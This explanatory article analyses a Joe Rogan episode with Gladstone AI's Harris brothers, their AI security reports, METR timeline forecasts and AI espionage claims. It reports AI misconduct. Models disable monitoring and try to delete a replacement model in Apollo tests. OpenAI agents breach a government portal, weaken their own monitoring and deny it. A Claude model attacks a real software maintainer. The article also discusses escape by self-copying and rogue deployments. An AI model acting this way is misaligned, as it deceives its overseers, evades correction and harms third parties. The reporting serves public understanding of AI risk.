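# Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI on The Joe Rogan Experience #2311 (April 2025)

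## Who are the guests, and what had they published before the episode?

Episode #2311 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, released on 25 April 2025, is a conversation of almost three hours between Joe Rogan and the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. Jeremie is the chief executive and Edouard the chief technology officer of Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government on AI and national security. Three days before the episode, the brothers published *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a 62-page report, with parts blacked out, on how the United States could build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the most capable humans) without China stealing or sabotaging it. They had been on the show once before, in episode #2156 in May 2024, two months after an earlier report, commissioned by the State Department, made the news.

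Both brothers went from academia to a start-up before taking up the subject. Jeremie did graduate work on the foundations of quantum mechanics, which he told Rogan was a mistake, and dropped out to start a company. His first was SharpestMinds, an AI mentoring marketplace where students learn for free until they get a job, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Jeremie Harris*. The brothers' AI company went through the start-up incubator Y Combinator while Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, was running it. They say conversations with friends at OpenAI in 2020 persuaded them to move into national security. They founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, who had been the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*. Jeremie also co-hosts a weekly AI news podcast. Gladstone's two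 big reports are both based on interviews, so much of the brothers' authority depends on whom they managed to interview.

### The 2024 report

The brothers started briefing US officials in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the article that broke the news of the report, many of those officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that another department was responsible for them. Late that year, the brothers interested the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose remit includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022, after more briefings from Gladstone, the Bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The company had therefore helped to create the demand for the work it was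 then paid to do, which is ordinary in consulting.

The resulting 247-page action plan was published on 11 March 2024. *Defense in Depth*, its executive summary (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), describes thirteen months of work involving more than two hundred people, including officials from the US, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud companies and AI safety organisations, and formal and informal contacts at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. CNN's report, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* (Egan), also lists weapons specialists and top AI executives. A disclaimer on the first page states that the views are the authors' and do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. The phrase "commissioned by the State Department", which appeared in nearly every headline, therefore means that the department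 paid for the advice, not that it agreed with it. The department did not answer TIME's questions about what it decided.

The three authors named two dangers. Weaponization is the use of AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or digital attacks, or to run swarms of robots. Loss of control is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. They argued that competition between the labs makes both dangers worse, because the first company to reach human-level AI expects to take most of the profit, so labs are rewarded immediately for speed but mostly not for security.

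They proposed a remedy in five parts. The executive branch would impose interim safeguards and export controls within one to three years. Agencies would train staff and write contingency plans. The government would fund safety research. Congress would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license AI development, and would set rules for civil and criminal liability. The US would try to write the safeguards into international law, with an international agency to check compliance.

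The uproar was caused by a limit on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model. TIME described a lower threshold, above which a company would need the regulator's permission to train and deploy a model, and a higher one, above which training would be illegal. The regulator could raise the limit as evidence of safety came in, or lower it if existing models were found to have dangerous abilities. As an example, the plan put the limit just above the compute used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

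The reasoning depends on what Harris and colleagues called the breakout timeline, the time an actor starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the best in existence. Their example regime aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent, on worst-case assumptions, and they expected regulators to choose their own thresholds based on how much warning contingency planners needed. The GPT-4 threshold was therefore only an example, but it was the one concrete number most readers saw, and they understandably argued about it. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute, so any fixed limit becomes less effective over time. As one response, they suggested that the regulator explore blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient, though they acknowledged this might prove unworkable.

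The other contested proposal concerned model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The plan urged the authorities to consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison for offenders. Edouard told TIME that open source was generally wonderful and that they had spent a long time looking for a way around the recommendation. They kept it because users can cheaply strip the safety guardrails from a model whose weights they hold, and nobody can recall weights once they are out. At that point, he said, "all you can do is just take the damage."

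### How people took it, and what came of it

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training ban without some outside shock. Policy at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting duties, not prohibitions. Allen was sympathetic to the worry about open weights but asked whether a US ban would move the open-source community to Europe. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw both "a lot of hype" and real threats, though the headline called the report's proposal a good plan. *AI Safety Action Plan*, an early post in the AI safety community, was favorable, but its writer had only skimmed the full text.

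Other critics went for the evidence and the people. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* collected several of them:

- Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, endorsed a post that apparently mocked the survey as unscientific. Somebody commented under it that a Twitter poll would be more representative.
- The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Edouard had once written with interest about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world in pursuit of a trivial goal.
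- William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, called it silly to say that open-source AI would cause human extinction.
- Beall had left Gladstone and launched a political fundraising group for AI safety on the very day the report came out. Jeremie replied that Gladstone had no part in the timing, had taken no outside funding and had no ties to anyone with a stake in the result.

The complaint about sampling is the one that matters. Harris and colleagues sought out the people they spoke to, so their two hundred conversations can show that some lab staff are frightened, and of what, but not how common the fear is. Weiss-Blatt's point is about an author's interests and doesn't affect the argument. Falcon was responding to a headline. Harris and colleagues wrote of risks "up to and including" extinction in a footnote, and stated plainly that the timescale and degree of risk were highly uncertain and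 that some of their recommendations might be flawed.

A reader commenting on *On the Gladstone Report*, a review by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, raised a practical objection to compute limits. The reader predicted that chip makers with factories to pay for would lobby hard against any limit and demand to see a model that was already too dangerous to control, which nobody could have shown them in March 2024.

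The White House's AI plan of July 2025 was close to the reverse of what Gladstone had asked for. It set out to remove regulatory barriers and promote open models, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. No ceiling on training appeared either. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, puts the largest training runs behind 2026's models at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. With GPT-4 at the usual estimate of 2 × 10²⁵, the labs have exceeded the example limit by a factor of roughly 65.

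The federal government has since put part of the licensing idea into practice. By August 2026 three states had passed laws on frontier AI safety, Congress was weighing several bills, and the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to ARI's policy paper *Frontier AI Framework* (2026). Holding up models before release sounded outlandish in 2024, but the government now does it without the statute, agency and published rules that Gladstone spent most of its pages on. Anthropic, itself a frontier lab, has proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses.

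### The 2025 report

The brothers spent twelve months on the second report and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Their list of interviewees includes former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, people who had run hacking campaigns for governments, constitutional lawyers and builders of data centres. They also talked to dozens of congressional offices. In November 2024 they visited a working AI data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence people, to see it as an attacker would.

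The brothers name hardly any of their sources. A few exceptions appear in the footnotes, such as Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom they credit with points about sabotage between rival powers. Elsewhere they attribute quotations to "a former special forces operator" or "one former OpenAI researcher". They cover the most sensitive passages with black bars of random length so that nobody can guess the missing words. During the data centre visit, one operator described a way to knock out a $2 billion facility for about $20,000, and the site's own security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. The brothers had good reason to black out the method, since publishing it would help anyone who wanted to try it, but this means outside engineers can't check whether it would work.

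To their credit, Harris and Harris included some disagreement in their report. One former OpenAI researcher rejected their view that lab executives underestimate foreign spying, and guessed that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and did not care. Some current OpenAI staff disputed a former colleague's scorn for the company's board. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's TIME article from the day the report was published, reported that OpenAI said the claims about its security failings "appear outdated". The brothers told Perrigo that an unredacted version of the report had circulated inside the White House in the preceding weeks. The White House did not comment.

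It is not clear who paid for this work. The summary, introduction and conclusion name no client, and the first page has no government disclaimer like the one in the 2024 report. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch'* called the report "government-sponsored", but it was summarising Perrigo's article, where the only government connection given is that Gladstone consults for the US government. Jeremie said in March 2024 that Gladstone had taken no outside funding, but he was talking about the earlier report.

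Both documents describe labs that are insecure, racing, and may build something they cannot control, but nearly all their recommendations differ. The 2024 plan was to cap training runs, license the companies, and extend these rules abroad by treaty. By 2025 the priority was to secure American AI development, possibly inside a national project, meaning a government-backed programme to build superintelligence, often compared to the Manhattan Project. Harris and Harris set treaties aside for the time being, reporting that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they wanted the US to actively slow China's progress. They also raised the standard for adequate protection, adopting a scale published by the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. At SL5, model weights should survive top-priority operations by the most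 capable states.

The shift was more gradual than the titles suggest. During the research for the first report, a lab employee took Jeremie aside on a tour, urged him to "be more ambitious" and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier research. He did not do so then. Even in 2025 the brothers formally took no side on whether a national project should go ahead, and Perrigo and the podcaster Nathan Labenz both described their 2025 report as neutral. Its introduction is less neutral, opening with America's "historic opportunity" to build superintelligence. Labenz, who interviewed the pair for The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, read the report's long list of vulnerabilities as a reason not to start such a project.

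### The conversation with Rogan

Rogan began by asking what time it was on the doomsday clock for AI. According to the automatic transcript in Speak's *#2311*, Jeremie answered within a minute by citing a measurement from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. At about 2:20 the conversation moved to quantum computing, which Jeremie expected to arrive too late to matter. By 3:30 it had moved on to the bad habits of academia, television producers who take credit for other people's shows, and jiu-jitsu. They returned to quantum computing at 12:30 and turned to the definition of superintelligence at 14:00. The remaining two and a half hours or so covered the contest with China, export controls, tariffs and the return of manufacturing to the US, the security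 of AI infrastructure, loss of control, and a proposal to put time limits on lawsuits that hold up construction.

Edouard defined human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, as AI that is as smart as a smart person at everything that can be done on a computer, from ordering food to writing software to trading stocks. He defined superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence, in the 2025 report) as AI that is far smarter than the smartest human. He admitted that people in the field squabble over the wording. Such a system, he said, might be as far ahead of an adult as the adult is of a toddler, and he asked, "how would a toddler control you?"

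The image of toddlers and their parents conveys the size of the gap well, and he used it again with Labenz, calling it the very minimum that most useful definitions imply. But it assumes, without showing, that people wouldn't gain enough of an advantage from designing AI systems and testing them before release. Toddlers can't do either with their parents. The definition of human-level AI that Edouard gave Rogan is also looser than the one Gladstone had given the State Department. In 2024 Harris and colleagues reserved "AGI" for a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. A system could meet Edouard's definition without meeting that one, which matters for anyone checking the brothers' forecasts.

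In the week of the episode, the press covered the report and its claims about data centres more than the conversation. Some weeks later, near the start of episode #2331, Rogan talked for about twelve minutes about a clause in a budget bill then before Congress that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. He was "astonished and appalled" by it, according to *Joe Rogan on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writer was surprised that Rogan did not connect the clause with Donald Trump's venture capital backers, including Marc Andreessen, who had recently complained on the show about the Biden administration's approach to regulating AI. It is unknown whether anything the Harris brothers told Rogan contributed to his reaction.

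## How soon did they expect superintelligence, and did they think it could be controlled?

When Rogan asked about the doomsday clock, Jeremie said that AI systems succeed half the time at AI research tasks that take a person an hour, and that the length of these tasks doubles every four months. If the trend continues, by 2027 AI systems will succeed half the time at tasks that take a researcher a month. According to the transcript in Speak, he added that people in the labs consider human-level AI in 2027 or 2028 plausible but not certain. He personally expected superintelligence very soon afterwards.

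### What METR measured

The numbers come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software. In a three-second task, the AI has to pick out the shell script from four files. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, ideally thirty times faster. The longest tasks take 30 hours.

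Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours in total, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of a task. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time themselves. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and they fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The values of h and β are fitted separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

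GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Kwa and colleagues published their study in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. This is the "hour" Jeremie was talking about. Across all the models, they found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

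Jeremie's four-month doubling time is the recent rate. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from the 2024 models alone, but had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. So four months was at the fast end of what anyone could defend in April 2025. Jeremie did say "right now", but he never mentioned the slower long-run figure.

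He and Edouard simplified in other ways too. Jeremie described the tasks as AI research, but only seven of the 170 were machine-learning research problems. Edouard's examples, ordering food and booking a flight, aren't much like the other tasks. Succeeding half the time is also a low bar. For 80% reliability, Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter, which cuts Claude's from an hour to 10 to 15 minutes. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), at the long-run rate of improvement, AI takes about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time. METR (2026) also explained that a time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace. It is commonly misread as how long the AI can work alone, but the AI usually finishes much faster than the human.

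The horizon estimates for individual models are unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed around 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but it failed everything between two and four hours, which lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later set of 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters more for the history of the trend than for Jeremie's forecast, which starts at one hour, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length from there.

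### Working the sum

Jeremie's arithmetic was right for the rate he chose. A working month is 167 hours, and getting there from one hour takes about 7.4 doublings. At four months each, that takes 29 or 30 months from March 2025, to autumn 2027. At seven months each, it takes until mid-2029, which is also the central estimate of Kwa and colleagues.

For the end of 2026, 21 months after March 2025, the four-month rate predicts a horizon of about 38 hours and the seven-month rate predicts 8 hours.

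METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and the length of task they can finish is now doubling about every 3.6 months. A projection using the four-month doubling time was almost exactly right, while one using the seven-month doubling time was off by a factor of five.

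Margins on earlier models suggest that the 40-hour figure is not very reliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval was wide partly because METR (2026) had no tasks over 30 hours in March 2026; the November update added longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 40-hour figure anywhere from 17 to 92. The rate of growth is much more certain, because the same error would shift the March 2025 figure the same way, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

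The pace has also surprised people who follow it professionally. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave only a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. A working month is two doublings beyond a working week, and at the current rate the horizon would reach it in the summer of 2027.

It is much more doubtful that a month on METR's tasks amounts to a month of a researcher's work. METR can score most of its tasks automatically, and companies can train models hard on that sort of problem. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How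 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this complaint most sharply, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the time horizons people infer by extending METR's trend are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap was foreseeable, because when Kwa and colleagues tested AI on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix a problem than its maintainers did, and the AI systems performed in line with the contractors' times. An AI's horizon is therefore much shorter than the headline figure when measured against an employee who already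 knows the job. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, which familiarity with the job doesn't obviously explain.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Jeremie argued that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI. Human-level AI can by definition do whatever a smart person can do on a computer, and AI research is largely done on a computer. So whoever builds human-level AI also gets automated AI researchers, which can build better AI, which does still better research. In their 2025 report, Harris and Harris described the result as millions of AI agents working at the speed of computers. According to the lab insiders they interviewed, this is the labs' plan, and it needs no major new idea.

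Everything up to the automated researchers follows from the definition. The rest is an empirical claim about how much faster research goes with many more researchers. The main objection is that compute would still limit the pace, because AI researchers learn by running experiments on expensive chips. A lab that has enough chips for a hundred large experiments a month can't run a thousand just because it has ten times as many researchers. The extra researchers can help it choose better experiments, but at some point more thinking stops helping.

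METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on this. The evaluators, who had unusual access to the company, concluded that its AI was improving at roughly twice the earlier rate, with 1.3 to 3 times as a reasonable range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

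This is the best public evidence on the question, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions. The first is that AI will soon do all of AI research, which Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating up to superintelligence, even with no additional chips, but he calls such an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". It requires better AI to supply more research labour, that labour to produce more research despite limited experiments, and the research to produce better AI, with each cycle gaining enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. A doubling of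 speed without hitting the compute limit rules out the strongest forms of the objection that compute will hold back progress, which Davidson says some economists had endorsed. But he always thought it more plausible that compute would become a constraint later, and that question is still open. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, which extra researchers can't provide.

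In a footnote, Harris and Harris reported lab insiders as saying that AI had written as much as 50% of their lab's codebase by February 2025 and would reach 75% by the end of the year. They didn't name the lab, so nobody outside it can check whether the forecast came true. A codebase includes years of accumulated work, so to have written half of it by early 2025, AI must have replaced a lot of old human code or added a great deal of its own. The insiders may have meant half of the new code. In either case, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the speed of research, because writing code is only part of the job.

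### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment changed some well-known forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They define this as AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task, a higher bar than Edouard's "smart person", will exist before 2028.

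Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

Prominent forecasters have since moved towards the estimate that the brothers relayed in April 2025. These shifts shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations, though, because METR's report was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues, and Jeremie also used METR's time horizons as evidence. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they were surprised. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, and forecasts that changed this much in three months could change again.

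### Did they think anyone could control it?

The brothers' considered view on whether superintelligence could be controlled was mixed, although Edouard's toddler comparison suggests that control is hopeless. They sounded gloomier in writing than on the show.

In their 2025 report, Harris and Harris said that alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10 to 80%, and rarely below 10%. They based this on conversations with 12 current or former researchers at frontier labs.

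Like the interviews for the 2024 report, these conversations can't show how common the worry is, and people who fear AI are presumably more likely to go into alignment research. They are an even worse guide to the true probability, because estimates ranging from 10 to 80% among people who have seen much the same evidence mostly reflect different hunches about a machine nobody has built. Harris and Harris also argued that financial interest doesn't explain the concern, since researchers with and without a stake in the labs gave similar answers. The comparison was worth making, but with only 12 people it could have detected only a huge difference.

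They also had some experimental evidence. In a cybersecurity test, the testers had mistakenly left the target offline, and OpenAI's o1-preview got the answer by another route they had accidentally left open. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that when o1 was led to believe it was being monitored and would be shut down, it tried to switch off the monitoring in 2% of cases. When it found memos about its own replacement, it tried to delete the new model in 13% of cases. The situations were staged and the rates were low, but nobody had asked the model to be subversive.

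They mainly criticized the labs' plan to have AI solve the control problem. They wrote that the plan for making AI more capable is clear, while the plan for controlling it is "a lot murkier". They thought even the most developed version of the labs' plan would require major breakthroughs in reading a model's internals to detect deception, and then a way to remove the deception rather than hide it. The labs would then have to hope that their methods still work on each new, more capable generation, and that AI is at least as good at control research as at making AI stronger. The Harrises doubted that reading a model's written reasoning would help for long, since models may learn to reason in ways people can't follow. On the show, Jeremie added that if a lab trains the reasoning to look good to people, the model may learn to be convincing instead of honest.

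Yet near the end of the episode he described the same plan much more kindly, as a "very precarious balance" that at least "isn't insane on the face of it". He said it was fortunate that the labs had made it central to their strategy. He then gave a reason for optimism that doesn't appear in the report's chapter on control. An AI trying to escape, say by copying itself onto outside servers, would have to get a long series of steps right. Early attempts would fail at some step, and people would notice and get another try.

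This protection is real, but it weakens as agents become more reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a hundred-step plan 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the plan 90% of the time. METR's trend, which Jeremie cited at the start of the show as evidence for human-level AI by 2027, shows AI systems getting better at long tasks, so it is also evidence that this protection is weakening. The protection also depends on somebody watching and being able to recognize a failed attempt.

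The Harrises said they were optimistic that control "can be solved well enough" for a national project, because some of America's best people are working on it and because the country can't let fear of failure hold it back in a race with China. The race is a reason to want a solution, but it doesn't make one more likely. They also conceded that a superintelligence with goals different from ours probably couldn't be contained in the long run. They still recommended containment, mainly to provide early warning on the way to superintelligence.

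### What the models did in 2026

Edouard expected a shock "over the next few months", probably a survivable one, such as a major hack by someone malicious using freely available AI. He thought it would wake people up, as Pearl Harbor did. Jeremie cut in with "or years", which turned out to be closer. When incidents did become frequent, many involved the companies' own agents.

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government heard about it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely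 unacceptable". OpenAI then described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that the company said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

This fits Jeremie's staged picture fairly well, because the failures were visible and limited. It fits less well with his hope that people would catch breakouts promptly, since Australia didn't find out for three months. Agents that interfere with monitoring also threaten the detection he was counting on. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents there plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal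 "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

One of the brothers' gloomier predictions held up poorly. Many lab insiders had told them that management would respond to signs of deception with a superficial fix and release the model anyway. But in September 2026 OpenAI, despite heavy commercial pressure, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

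The episode is less reassuring about the technical problem. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the previous version, OpenAI called that version its most aligned model. A new test measured whether a model goes beyond what its instructions allow when a task is very hard or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The next version then failed OpenAI's alignment tests. Evidently a lab can eliminate a behaviour on one test and still not know what its next model will do.

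A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. With internet access on and safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

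## How strong is the evidence for their claims about spying and foreign influence?

About 23 minutes into the episode, Jeremie told Rogan that there is "not a single lab right now that isn't being spied on successfully", and that the spies are Chinese. According to the transcript in Speak, he called it "extremely clear" that the top labs' secrets are being stolen. In their 2025 report, Harris and Harris wrote that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party). The written version is more hedged and also claims less, because a lab can have an informant on its staff or a hacker on its network without having lost anything important.

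In their chapter on personnel, the brothers advise readers to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret the American labs know and has passed these secrets on to Chinese companies. A footnote says they have no specific information on which companies, but names Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a few others as likely candidates. The assumption is sensible for anyone designing a secure project, but on the show it came across as something they had found out.

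### What the claim rests on

The lab insiders the brothers interviewed could describe security weaknesses first-hand. A former OpenAI researcher said he knew of a flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and of another that would have let any employee take weights off the servers unnoticed. He said the company left both unfixed for months after security staff and managers learned of them. If he is right, the weights could have been stolen, but he didn't say that anyone had stolen them. The brothers added that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too, but that doesn't follow, because the researcher chose to tell them.

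The brothers' own experience is better evidence that the labs leak. As early as 2020, when they were independent researchers, people were giving them updates on confidential training runs. An intelligence service could presumably have learned at least as much.

Insiders interviewed for the 2024 report said that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. This is the most serious allegation, but the Harrises don't name a lab, a model or a date, and they don't explain how the insiders knew.

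Former officials supplied the most confident judgements. One, with long experience in counterintelligence, thought the Party had almost certainly penetrated all the labs severely. The report's headline claim is worded so similarly that it may be based largely on his judgement. A former senior intelligence official described non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to its university students. If these people were drawing on classified evidence, their opinions deserve a lot of weight. But a counterintelligence officer's job is also to assume the worst, and outsiders can't tell how much of the judgement comes from evidence and how much from professional habit.

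The rest of their case is inference. The brothers wrote that the labs' secrets "clearly aren't hard for them to steal", and concluded that we should assume China has them. Some theft is likely when a capable thief has a strong motive and the target is badly guarded, but that doesn't show that China has every secret from every lab.

Edouard told Rogan a story to show how far states will go to spy. In 1945, Soviet children gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal of the United States, which he hung in his office. The seal contained a listening device with no power source of its own. It worked only while Soviet agents outside aimed radio waves at it, so they could switch it off whenever the embassy searched for bugs. A British radio operator overheard the ambassador by chance, and the Americans found the device in 1952.

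The story shows that a good operation can run for seven years without the target noticing, so a lab that has found no spies can't conclude that it has none. But the story isn't evidence for or against there being spies at OpenAI or Google. Jeremie added that, according to one of his advisers, governments use the least advanced tool that will do the job, so the hacks we hear about are never their best. This is plausible, but someone who reasons this way will treat a discovered hack as evidence of spying without treating the lack of one as evidence against it.

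### The public cases

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then setting up another. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts each of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

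In August, less than seven months after Ding's espionage convictions, the judge threw them out because there was too little evidence that he intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding faced up to ten years on each theft count and was sentenced to one day less than a year, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

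Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities. The department can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so they don't fill the gap the judge found.

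The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* sums up the ruling well when it says the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state". The case supports the brothers' concerns about security, because an employee spent eleven months copying files from Google, whose data centres, Edouard told Rogan, have some of the best private security in the world. It doesn't support the claim that China is stealing models, because the secrets the Justice Department lists concern hardware and the software that runs it, not model weights.

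The best-known breach of a frontier lab happened in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had gotten into OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

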